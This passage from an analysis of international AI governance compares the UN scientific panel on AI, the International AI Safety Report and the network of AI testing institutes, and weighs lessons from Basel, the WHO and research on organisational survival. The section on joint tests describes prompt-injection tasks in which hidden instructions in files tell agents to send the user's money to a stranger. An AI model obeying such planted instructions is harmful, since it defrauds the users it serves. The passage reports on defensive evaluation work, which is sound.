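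Some bodies fall between these two models. The biodiversity panel, IPBES, also has governments approve its summaries, but usually in less detail. Its assessments take about three years, and it accepts government reports and indigenous knowledge as evidence. The UN's committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, is closer to the AI panel. Governments supply it with data and comment on drafts but do not approve the results.

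Pouget and colleagues thought UNSCEAR's model would suit AI less well than the IPCC's, because radiation science is fairly stable, UNSCEAR doesn't assess the economic benefits of nuclear technology, and only 31 countries sit on its committee. The General Assembly then gave governments an even smaller role in the AI panel than they have in UNSCEAR.

If governments do accept any findings on AI as their own, they will probably do so through the Global Dialogue. The "common understandings" planned for 2027 would be a separate, negotiated text that the panel doesn't write. This protects the panel's findings from the negotiators, but it also lets governments leave out whatever they dislike without explaining what is wrong with the evidence.

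### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, almost four months after its first meeting. By then the members had met in person for three days and online more than 60 times. That is very fast for 40 people from different disciplines and regions, most of whom presumably had other jobs.

Setting up the panel had taken much longer, almost 17 months from the decision to create it until its members took their seats. Most of the delay therefore came from negotiating the panel's terms and finding its members, and the panel won't have to repeat the negotiations for every report.

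The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first report is preliminary, and its next annual report will inform the Dialogue in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The panel can respond sooner with briefs. Its September brief on the OpenAI agents came out about two months after the incident, as an advance unedited version. Oweke points out that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, so the panel gains some of this speed by checking less.

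The panel's scope is very wide. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven domains, ranging from AI science and economics to security, human rights, child safety and governance. The panel covered all seven in fewer than 40 pages before the references. In the findings by domain, security, technical systems and the environment share about three pages.

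A wide scope is especially useful to governments that have no AI developers and little interest in debates about superintelligence. The report describes machine translations into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". Such an error matters a great deal to a hospital that uses the software, but a group that worked only on frontier risks would probably have left it out.

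The panel also said it did not know whether productivity gains on single tasks would add up to gains for whole economies, or how AI would affect overall employment. It found little evidence on whether existing governance measures work. It noted that in safety testing, government experts mostly receive the data that developers choose to share, and the panel's mandate from the General Assembly hasn't changed this.

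It is harder to tell how much the members agreed. According to its disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Forty people probably could not have finished in under four months under a stricter rule. But the disclaimer doesn't identify who disagreed with what, so readers can't distinguish a claim that all 40 accept from one that several doubt.

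Belonging to the UN may also have affected what the panel wrote. The panel starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost forum for global risks on this scale, and later calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and developers. The wording is mild, and the panel presents the platform as an addition to other venues. But the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, and a government that already suspects the UN of overreach could cite these passages as evidence.

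### Members who work for technology companies

Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. He doubts that the panel can stay free of industry influence, and notes that some of these companies face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

The rules deal with conflicts of interest mainly through disclosure. Candidates had to declare any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their declarations up to date. As UN experts on mission, members also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, which includes an employer. The resolution bars UN employees from membership but not employees of AI companies. It doesn't say when a member with a conflict of interest must leave the room or stop drafting.

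The panel has good reason to want some members with ties to industry. By its figures, private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, so anyone who has recently helped to build one probably works for a company. University researchers also often depend on industry money.

The text doesn't read as if companies had softened it. The panel wrote that developers largely design the methods for testing their own models, and that the public therefore depends on "developer goodwill". Its September brief criticised how developers train AI agents.

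On the day the panel released that brief, a reporter asked about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Her answer suits her employer, but it is poor evidence that her job influenced her view. Ressa, a journalist, also criticised all-or-nothing talk about AI risk at the same event, and Bengio asked for a rational discussion that includes the severity of the risks.

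The more serious worry is that in a group that works by broad consensus, a few members can get a sentence weakened or dropped without the final report showing it. The panel could reduce this risk by publishing each member's declared interests next to the chapters that member drafted.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, a second scientific assessment, takes a different approach to company expertise. The British government commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Bengio chairs this report too.

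The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February. The companies that reviewed it included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none of the listed writers gives an AI developer as an affiliation. The developers could correct mistakes and argue for changes, which the writers could reject. This seems a better way to get the developers' knowledge than making their staff authors, although companies may explain less when none of their staff are writers.

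Governments have a similar advisory role. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an expert to an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. The writers had full discretion over the content, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it.

However, the report depends heavily on one government. Its secretariat is in Britain's AI Security Institute and gets help from Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. The British government alone set the procedures for the first edition.

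| | UN panel on AI | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | UN General Assembly | Two UN organisations | British government, with summit backing |
| Governments' role in the text | Views on the panel's work, no approval | Review drafts and approve the summary line by line | Nominated experts comment |
| Final say | The panel | Governments on the summary, scientists on the full report | Chair and writing team |
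| Frequency | Yearly, plus briefs | Five to seven years | About yearly |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Climate change | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI |

The British-led report was published much faster than the UN panel's. An interim version came out in May 2024, six months after the summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. The UN panel's preliminary report came 21 months after the Assembly's decision. Britain could choose a chair and provide staff, while the UN first had to negotiate with 193 states.

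The United States backed the first edition of the safety report, which was produced outside the UN, but declined to back the second. Its objection to the UN panel was partly about the UN, but since it also withdrew from this British-led report, it probably has broader doubts about international assessments of AI risk. Creating the panel outside the UN might therefore not have secured American support.

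### Do two assessments work better than one?

Pouget and colleagues argued in August 2024 that no single body could produce both an assessment with wide political support and an assessment of frontier models, and that a body that tried would probably do both badly. The first kind has to include many governments and topics, which makes it slow. The second has to be quick and technically deep, so it needs a narrow scope and independent scientists.

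They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would run a broad process, much like the IPCC's, with close government involvement and a cycle of several years. A separate organisation would publish an assessment of risks from advanced AI at least once a year, with scientists in control. They considered three hosts for it: the network of AI safety institutes, the OECD, and the International Science Council, a non-governmental association of scientific bodies. The two efforts would share information but not depend on each other.

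By 2026 there were two reports, but not the two that Pouget and colleagues had proposed. The General Assembly had chosen a scientist-led panel, which Pouget and colleagues had warned against because they feared it would dilute the content on AI risks and lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

So far, being created by the UN has not kept the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from writing bluntly about risk. In July, the panel wrote that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. In September, it went further and described the traditional model of safeguarding AI systems as "unravelling".

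The safety report covers security risks in more depth than the UN panel does, as Pouget and colleagues expected. It has seven pages on cyberattacks and seven on biological and chemical risks, while the UN panel had to fit security into a few pages alongside the environment. A government official who wants to know which safeguards work against a particular threat would learn more from the safety report.

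Their argument about speed holds for the UN process they recommended but not for the one that exists, because the panel can already publish every year. Speed alone therefore no longer justifies a separate report, but depth does, and so does having a second team of writers who may notice what the first team missed.

Legitimacy is the hardest part to judge. Unlike the British-led report, the UN panel was appointed by 117 states and has members from countries such as Burkina Faso and Saint Kitts and Nevis. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres publicly supported the September brief on the day it came out. But his support doesn't mean that governments accept the findings as their own, and the panel's design doesn't require them to.

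The two reports complement each other to some extent. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 safety report to emerging risks, partly so that it would fit alongside the UN panel's work. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright, environmental impacts and other topics from the first edition. The UN panel cites the safety report as evidence, including for its point about developer goodwill.

This division of labour is informal and depends on a few people. Bengio chairs one report and co-chairs the other. Two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the safety report. The overlap saves work and avoids needless contradictions, but it also makes agreement between the two reports weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

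The safety report also still lacks the permanent host that Pouget and colleagues wanted for it. If Britain stopped providing the secretariat, the UN panel would have to cover frontier risks in much more depth or do without the work it now cites.

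## Can a network of national institutes work without a permanent secretariat?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members but no permanent secretariat. In its first two years, it still completed three joint tests of AI models and published a guide for testers. It managed this because a few member institutes, mainly Singapore's and Britain's, did a secretariat's work alongside their own.

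### From the Seoul statement to a new name

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU issued a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the network at the same summit, according to the CSIS think-tank paper *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The members first met in San Francisco that November. Kenya had joined by then, while Germany and Italy, which had signed the Seoul statement, took part only through the EU.

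The network's founding mission statement named four priorities: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. It created no secretariat, budget or voting rules, and members said only what they "plan" or "intend" to do. Just before the launch, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described the network as a gathering of entities, not yet an entity itself.

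The United States was the network's first chair. The US, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 model, in time for the network's launch. A second test followed in February 2025, and members had the results of a third ready for a meeting in Vancouver in July. The Australian Department of Industry (2025) lists every member except Kenya as attending that meeting.

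On 9 December 2025, the UK government announced that the network's members had confirmed its change of name in San Diego the week before. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, had reported the change a day earlier from a draft. Members have since put the new name on older work, which can make the date of the change confusing. For example, the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) first appeared in February 2025 but now carries the new name, after an update in June 2026.

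### How the members tested models together

Singapore led the second test, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. To find out whether a model's safeguards work in languages other than English, the members translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download, in ten languages. Another AI model judged the answers, and human annotators from the institutes checked its judgements.

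The AI judge was unreliable in some languages, disagreeing with the annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Often it accepted a harmful answer because the answer began with a warning.

The members applied these lessons in the third test. They used two AI judges instead of one and kept the judges' ratings on a separate sheet so that the annotators would be less tempted to copy them. This time they tested AI agents, with Singapore leading the part on fraud and leaks of private information and Britain leading the part on cybersecurity. Nine of the ten members took part, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute.

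| Member | Main contributions to the third test |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Ran the main fraud and leakage tests, wrote the annotators' guide, led the analysis |
| UK | Led the cybersecurity part and ran tests for it |
| EU | Ran cybersecurity tests and analysed the agents' transcripts |
| Australia | Ran cybersecurity tests, checked Singapore's English annotations |
| France | Supplied tasks, rewrote the AI judges' instructions, tested another model |
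| South Korea | Tested how model size and settings affect safety |
| Japan | Translated tasks, checked Singapore's English annotations |
| Kenya | Wrote ten fraud tasks, translated others |
| Canada | Translated tasks, analysed cybersecurity transcripts |

The United States isn't among the listed participants in either the second or the third test.

In the fraud and leakage part, two agents each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. Some harmless tasks were easy to get wrong. In one, the agent was asked to post some tweets and had to notice that one of them contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so the agents couldn't do any real damage.

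*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because the pass rate partly measures competence. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using a tool incorrectly, and in English the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

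The members also had different ideas about scoring. The original instructions asked the AI judges to work out whether a task was malicious and then rate what the agent did. The French institute pointed out that the testers already knew which tasks were malicious. It wrote new instructions that skipped the first step and also asked whether the agent's tools had worked. Skipping that step could matter a lot, because the judges had mistaken some malicious tasks for harmless ones, including a request to move money out of stolen accounts.

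Human annotators also disagreed with each other about how to interpret some tasks, for example whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some readily marked unclear cases as impossible to assess, while others forced themselves to choose between pass and fail. A secretariat could have written clearer rules before the test, but only after someone had found out where the members disagreed.

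In the cybersecurity part, Britain, the EU and Australia ran two models with the same settings, and then each country or bloc changed different settings. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), hardly improved the results. The testers also found faults in the test environment in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so they may have underestimated what the models can do. A single institute could have found this, but it would have needed more time and computing power.

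### What the network produced in 2026

The network mainly produced documents in 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the eight points of agreement and five open questions that members published in February. Members agreed, for example, that testers should decide what they are testing for before they start, and that reports should include estimates of uncertainty. They couldn't agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be.

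In July, the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote it for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can score. It explains how to choose a test, get a model to show its full abilities and find errors in the test code.

The guide doesn't cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, or tests of how a model tends to behave. It refers readers elsewhere for most of the problems specific to testing agents. It made sense for the members to begin with automated tests, since new evaluators will probably run these first.

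The omission of guidance on interpreting results is more surprising, because the members named such guidance in their 2024 mission statement as an example of what they planned to develop together. Without it, a tester in Nairobi and another in Ottawa could follow the same steps, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release.

Three members also wrote papers on open questions from February. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it, Canada's discussed which details evaluators should publish, and France's discussed what to test first when money and time are short. The members plan to produce more guidance, especially on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

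### Three options for a secretariat

Before the San Francisco launch, The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, recommended a secretariat for the network. In *Safer together*, it compared a secretariat that rotates between members, one that stays in a single country, and one hosted by an intergovernmental organisation such as the UN or the OECD.

The British role since December 2025 falls between the first two. The UK government announced it without an end date, but UK AISI later described Britain as the coordinator "in 2026", which suggests another member may take over.

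The Future Society expected a rotating secretariat to share influence fairly and bring in different specialisms. In 2026 members got much of this without rotation, because different institutes led different papers. The predicted drawbacks were drifting priorities and the loss of experience at each handover. Priorities did shift at the meeting where Britain became coordinator, when the network dropped "safety" from its name. But the change probably came from national governments, because the American and British institutes had already dropped the word from their own names. Less experience was lost than one might expect, because Singapore stayed involved after leading the second joint test and one part of the third. Handing over the coordinator's own files and contacts would better test how much experience rotation loses.

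A secretariat fixed in one country was supposed to offer stability and an established organisation to draw on. Britain's record supports this so far, although one year is too short to judge stability in the long term. The guide was finished five months after the list of agreed points, and the British institute had money to spare for coordination. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* gives older figures of £100 million for the British institute and $10 million for the American one in 2024/25, but the British sum wasn't for a single year.

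The main risk of this version was that the host country would dominate, or seem to. In 2026, the clearest outside influence on the network's guidance came from the United States, not Britain. The July guide builds mainly on a draft by NIST, the agency that houses the American institute. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST wrote that the February agreement reflected many of its institute's efforts, and that the institute would continue to advocate for American interests. A member with a good draft and many experts can therefore shape the result wherever the secretariat is.

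In theory, an intergovernmental host offered the most benefits: a way to involve countries that have no institute, access to expert networks, legal immunity, and funding in proportion to national wealth. The British arrangement provides few of them. Meetings alongside major AI conferences give members access to researchers and companies, but in July 2026 the network still had only the ten members that its founders had called "initial". Britain's role gives the network no immunity of its own, and the announcement of the role mentioned no shared budget.

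The Future Society also warned that a host such as the UN or the OECD could slow the work down, distract from frontier risks and make it harder to work with companies. The network has stayed outside both, avoided the delays and kept talking to industry. But it has still lost focus on frontier risks, since its first guide leaves out most of the tests that would reveal whether a frontier model is dangerous.

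Adan and colleagues proposed a secretariat with both permanent and rotating members. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, would have permanent places, and one to three other members would rotate through. A joint fund would pay for the secretariat and help poorer members take part. The permanent places would reduce the loss of experience at each handover, but they would also give two countries a permanent advantage over the rest.

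### Why countries adopt the Basel Committee's rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a network that works without a treaty. Central bank governors from a group of large industrial economies created it at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed and left foreign banks with unpaid currency trades. Under the committee's charter, its decisions have no legal force.

In 1988, the Basel Committee agreed that international banks should have capital, meaning mainly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, worth at least 8% of their risk-adjusted assets. Its members adopted the rule at home, as did nearly every other country with international banks.

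One reason was that the negotiators came from central banks and supervisory agencies that could write the rule into their own banking regulations, or at least enforce it once their legislatures had acted. Most of the AI institutes can only advise and test. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. A code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the act already requires their tests to be valid and reproducible, so the network's guidance could gain practical force in Europe if the AI Office used it to judge those tests.

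The committee also has a secretariat, provided by the Bank for International Settlements and staffed mostly by people on loan from member institutions. They can keep a negotiation going between meetings and help check what members do afterwards. Since 2012, the committee has published assessments of its members' rules. In 2014, it graded the EU's bank capital rules "materially non-compliant". It couldn't force the EU to change them, but investors could read the grade. The AI network has no comparable review of its members.

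Market pressure was also a large part of why countries adopted a common capital standard. In January 1987, the United States and Britain proposed their own joint standard. Japanese and other foreign banks wanted to do business in New York and London, so their governments had good reason to agree on a common rule. Later, a bank that fell short of the rule could expect to pay more to borrow, and foreign supervisors could refuse to let it open a branch.

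The same pressure would be harder to put on AI developers. A country that turns away a weak foreign bank can usually find another, but a country that turns away an untested frontier model may leave its own companies with a worse one. Large customers or insurers could still insist on tests that follow the network's guidance. The network is relying on similar demand, since it expects businesses to need good evaluators before they adopt AI.

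Even if it met all three conditions, the AI network would have a harder subject than the Basel Committee. A supervisor can calculate a bank's capital ratio from its accounts, while the network's members couldn't always agree on whether an agent had passed a test. China is also not a member of the network, whereas the Basel Committee's founders included the main banking centres of the time.

Wide adoption didn't guarantee good rules. Britain's Northern Rock met its capital requirements shortly before a run on the bank in 2007. If countries copied a flawed AI test into their laws, they would all overlook the same danger.

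### The case for staying informal and the case for a treaty

The best argument for keeping the network informal is that the United States still takes part. An administration that voted against the UN's scientific panel seems unlikely to ratify a treaty on AI testing, but its institute hosted the network's meeting in San Diego. Because the network is informal, members didn't need any parliament's approval to give it a name and purpose that Washington accepted, though doing so narrowed its mission.

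A small group can also work quickly. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares groups that could set AI standards together. It rates the like-minded countries that signed in Seoul high on expertise and on keeping up with the technology, but low on legitimacy, meaning broad participation and endorsement. A globally inclusive group gets the opposite ratings. These ratings are the paper's own judgements, but the network's first two years fit them fairly well.

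Informality also lets members choose what to share with whom. Adan and colleagues warned that developers may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know the results will be shared widely. In October 2026, Britain and Canada agreed to use the channels of Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, where appropriate for sensitive reports on AI security, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). This is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but six of the network's ten members are outside the alliance and may never see the most worrying findings.

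The case for a treaty is that informal cooperation depends on goodwill. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. Both governments belonged to the network, but membership gave Britain no right to object. A treaty could create that right and oblige its members to make testing compulsory at home, accept each other's results and report serious incidents.

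More people began to ask for binding rules that autumn. About 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a register of security incidents. They argued that companies' voluntary commitments weren't enough, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

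The network's members are divided. The leaders of Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission signed the September call to explore a new institution under the UN. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) does not list the leaders of the United States, Britain or France among the signatories. A treaty among the supporters alone would not bind the United States.

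The members could get a permanent secretariat without waiting for a treaty, as the Basel Committee did. At the Financial Stability Board's cost of about CHF 400,000 per person, five staff would cost roughly CHF 2 million a year. They could keep records, prepare the next joint test and collect the scoring rules that members have already argued over. They could also work with the UN's scientific panel on what to measure. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) recommends this link. But the staff couldn't make a government share a model or test result it wanted to keep private.

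## How does an insecure mandate or budget affect a body's authority?

Institutional insecurity is the risk that someone will withdraw a body's mandate, money, staff, host or access at short notice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is about as insecure as a working body can be, because its ten members have not promised each other any money or staff and any of them could stop attending at any time.

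There is some evidence that an insecure mandate or budget weakens a body's authority, but there are two exceptions. The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization has monitored the world for nuclear explosions for almost 30 years, although the treaty has never taken effect. The Financial Action Task Force led countries across most of the world to change their banking laws while its own mandate was temporary and had to be renewed repeatedly.

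### Where an organisation gets its authority

*The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (Barnett and Finnemore, 1999) argues that many theories leave out much of what international organisations do by treating them as tools that states create to solve a problem and will abandon when they stop being useful.

An alternative account starts from the sociologist Max Weber's idea of rational-legal authority, in which people accept a bureaucracy's decisions because it applies general rules impersonally and its staff know the subject. An organisation with this authority has some power separate from that of the states that founded it. For example, it can define who counts as a refugee, and governments and charities then organise their work around that category. An AI body could do the same with "dangerous capability" if enough developers and regulators adopted its definition.

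*Rules for the World* (2004), a later book by the same two scholars, describes three more sources of authority. States may have delegated a task to the organisation, it may serve values that many people share, or it may have expertise that others lack.

Insecurity can damage all four sources of authority. A body loses its delegated authority when its mandate lapses, and its expertise when its experts leave. If outsiders suspect that officials wrote a finding to please whoever renews their contracts, the body no longer looks impersonal or devoted to a common good, even if the finding is correct.

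Barnett and Finnemore's theory can't predict how much authority a body loses when its budget falls by a fifth. They accept this limit. They try to explain why a behaviour is possible or likely, and don't claim to have found laws.

### Five kinds of insecurity

An expiring mandate does most of its damage before the expiry date. Staff with good offers elsewhere start to leave, and managers choose projects they can finish in time. Companies may also wait to see whether the body survives before following its standards. Suppose, as an invented example, that following a testing standard would cost a developer $10 million, and that ignoring it would lose the developer $30 million in business if the body survives long enough to say so publicly. The developer would then expect to save money by ignoring the standard whenever it thinks the body has less than a one-in-three chance of surviving that long.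 Even a secure mandate may not be enough. If public criticism would cost the developer only $5 million, it would save money by ignoring the standard even if the body were certain to survive.

Voluntary funding narrows a body's expertise. When a donor pays for work on one subject, the body hires specialists in that subject, and a few years later it has little to say about anything else, even if no one has suppressed a finding. Donors can also make a body cautious, because a report that embarrasses a large donor a month before the donor decides on its next gift puts colleagues' jobs at risk.

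A body that depends on one host government is exposed to that country's elections and budget cuts. The secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, for example, works inside a British government institute, and a new minister could end the arrangement for reasons unrelated to the report. Foreign governments may also discount the body's findings as the host's own policy, so it can lose authority abroad even while its host supports it generously.

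The official who created a body with no basis in law can usually rename, shrink or close it by memo, even if it has a generous budget and a supportive host. Companies know that the body can't compel them to do anything, and they can't be sure that its successor would honour a promise of confidentiality, so they have good reason to share less information with it.

Members that can easily leave a body have influence over it even if they stay. A secretariat that fears losing its largest contributor may soften a draft before that government complains, and other members eventually notice that the secretariat applies the rules more leniently to that government. The threat of withdrawal is realistic. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations in a single memorandum, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

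A body can have several of these problems at once, but strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, an engineer considering a job offer may care more about whether the body receives steady membership fees than about the legal status of its founding treaty.

### How long international organisations last

Nobody seems to have measured these five effects on authority directly. Political scientists have mostly studied whether organisations survive, which is easier to measure.

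Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, a political scientist at Cambridge, traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39%, no longer existed. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and 47 of them had lasted less than ten years.

Most of these organisations ended because states decided to end them. States dissolved 58 outright, replaced 61 with a successor and merged about 40 into another organisation. Another 48 faded away, with no sign of activity for ten years. Only four ended because their founding treaty ran out. An expiry date therefore rarely ends a treaty organisation by itself, partly because few treaties contain one and partly because members who still want the organisation can extend the treaty.

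Organisations with worldwide membership lasted longer than regional ones, and technical or scientific organisations lasted longer than those concerned with security. It's hard to say whether an AI testing body would count as a technical organisation or a security one. Its daily work would be measurement, like that of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which has existed since 1875. But governments would want the results for national security, and might quarrel over them for that reason.

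Technical work doesn't protect an organisation that is still small and new. An international secretariat for standardising the names of drugs began work in 1902 and had nine member states when the First World War broke out. Travel became difficult, money ran short, and the secretariat soon stopped functioning. The World Health Organization took up the task decades later. In *What Kills International Organizations?*, which combines statistics with historical cases, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni names such external shocks as a leading factor in the death of organisations.

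An organisation can survive without achieving much, however. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 organisations that promote free trade among their members. She counted an organisation as alive if it met at least once a year and its members traded as much as their size, distance and shared language would predict, and as a zombie if it met but its members traded less than predicted. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were effectively dead.

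Gray attributes organisations' performance to the quality of their staff. Organisations did better if their secretariats could make decisions on their own and were in cities where people wanted to live. She had no direct measure of staff quality, so she used as a proxy the extra pay that the US State Department gives its diplomats for hardship in each city. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM is based in Georgetown, Guyana, where crime and poverty had worsened since the organisation's founding. A report that CARICOM commissioned found that young professionals stayed only long enough to put the job on their CVs.

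Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, also found that staff mattered, specifically how many an organisation had. Their sample covered 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014, of which 36 had died, 16 had been succeeded by a new organisation and 9 had become part of another. They used a Cox model, a statistical method that estimates how much a feature raises or lowers the risk that a surviving organisation will die in the next period.

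The clearest result concerned organisations with more than 50 permanent staff. In a model covering 1945 to 2014, they ran roughly a ninth of the risk of smaller organisations with otherwise similar features (the coefficient of −2.22 multiplies the risk by e^−2.22, or about 0.11). This estimate is very uncertain, as the standard error implies a 95% range for the multiplier from about 0.02 to 0.59.

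Large organisations are harder for states to end than small ones, but states have ended some. Only four large organisations in the sample had died, including the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. *The Death of Major International Organizations*, which focuses on such exceptions, finds 21 major organisations that have died since 1815.

Debre and Dijkstra suggest that staff could keep an organisation going by brokering compromises, finding new tasks or looking for new donors. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency campaigned for other governments to pay more and stayed open.

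The study's most surprising result is that treaty clauses that set an end date, allowed amendments or let members withdraw had no significant effect on an organisation's survival. Falling national income among the members also had no significant effect.

### What the correlations leave open

A large staff may be a sign of political support rather than a reason an organisation survives, because states give large staffs to organisations they already intend to keep. Debre and Dijkstra say they take no position on which way the causation runs.

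The staff counts add to the problem. They come from each organisation's last year in the data, and a failing organisation may well have lost staff by then. A check of older yearbooks found that few organisations had crossed the 50-person line, which is reassuring. But exact numbers were missing for a third of the sample, mostly for organisations that had failed, and these were coded as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff. Some failed organisations may therefore count as small only because nobody kept good records of them.

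The result on end dates is an even weaker guide for AI bodies. Debre and Dijkstra combine end dates and amendment procedures in a single yes-or-no variable, so their model can't isolate the effect of an expiring mandate. Most treaties also contain similar clauses, which leaves little variation to study.

Gray's proxy is also imperfect, because diplomats get hardship pay in poor or dangerous cities, and a poor or dangerous region may trade less however good its officials are. She controls for the members' income and for conflict between them, but national income doesn't capture everything that makes a place hard to trade with.

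All of this research covers formal organisations, usually with a secretariat and at least three member states. Nearly all AI bodies in 2026 fall outside that definition, including the UN's scientific panel, the network of institutes and the developers' non-profit.

A body can also lose its authority while it still exists. The League of Nations did not formally dissolve until 1946, but few governments had looked to it to prevent a war since the late 1930s.

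### The World Health Organization without its largest donor

The World Health Organization (WHO) is a specialised agency of the UN with a treaty, a permanent mandate and thousands of staff. By the standards of the survival research, it is very safe, but its funding is a weakness. Membership fees covered most of its budget in the early 1970s but less than a fifth by the early 2020s. Most of the rest came from governments and foundations, which usually specified how the WHO should spend it.

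Donors shaped the WHO's agenda. Polio eradication was for years the largest single item in its budget, while its work on heart disease, cancer and other chronic illnesses received little money relative to the number of people they kill. Polio eradication was reasonable to fund, but the WHO's members, who vote on its priorities every year, had limited power to move the money elsewhere.

In 2022, the WHO's member states agreed to raise their fees in stages until the fees covered half of its core budget. The increases had barely begun when President Trump gave notice in January 2025 that the United States would leave, which it did a year later. The United States had been the largest donor, giving more than $1 billion over 2022 and 2023. Under a condition that Congress set in 1948, it should have paid its outstanding fees before leaving, but it left about $260 million unpaid and the WHO had no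 practical way to collect.

The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and expected to lose nearly a quarter of its workforce by mid-2026. The resulting damage to its expertise may take years to show. A health ministry that gets a slow or superficial answer from the WHO will probably ask someone else next time.

Few other governments followed the United States out, though Argentina announced its departure. In May 2025, members adopted a pandemic preparedness agreement, with 124 states in favour and none against in the committee vote. They also approved another 20% increase in their fees. The exit of one powerful member seems to have persuaded at least some of the others to pay more.

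This fits *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, a conference paper that finds an organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leave, but that the exit of a leading regional power is associated with survival. Many of these powers later return, often after reforms. The link with survival may partly reflect which organisations such powers join. It may also not apply to the WHO, which is a global organisation, because the finding concerns the dominant members of regional ones.

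Debre and Dijkstra cite the sociologist Nitsan Chorev's account of how WHO officials also dealt with earlier pressure, by playing member states off against each other to protect the organisation's position. An AI body with a staff of 20 would have fewer members to play off against each other and fewer officials to do it.

### Nuclear monitoring without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 and can take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them, including the United States, China, India and Russia, have either not ratified it or withdrawn their ratification.

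While they wait, the signatories run a Preparatory Commission in Vienna. Although the commission is formally a temporary body for making preparations, it has built more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories around the world. They monitor the ground, oceans and air for shock waves and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles. The stations detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, the first in 2006, when the system was still incomplete.

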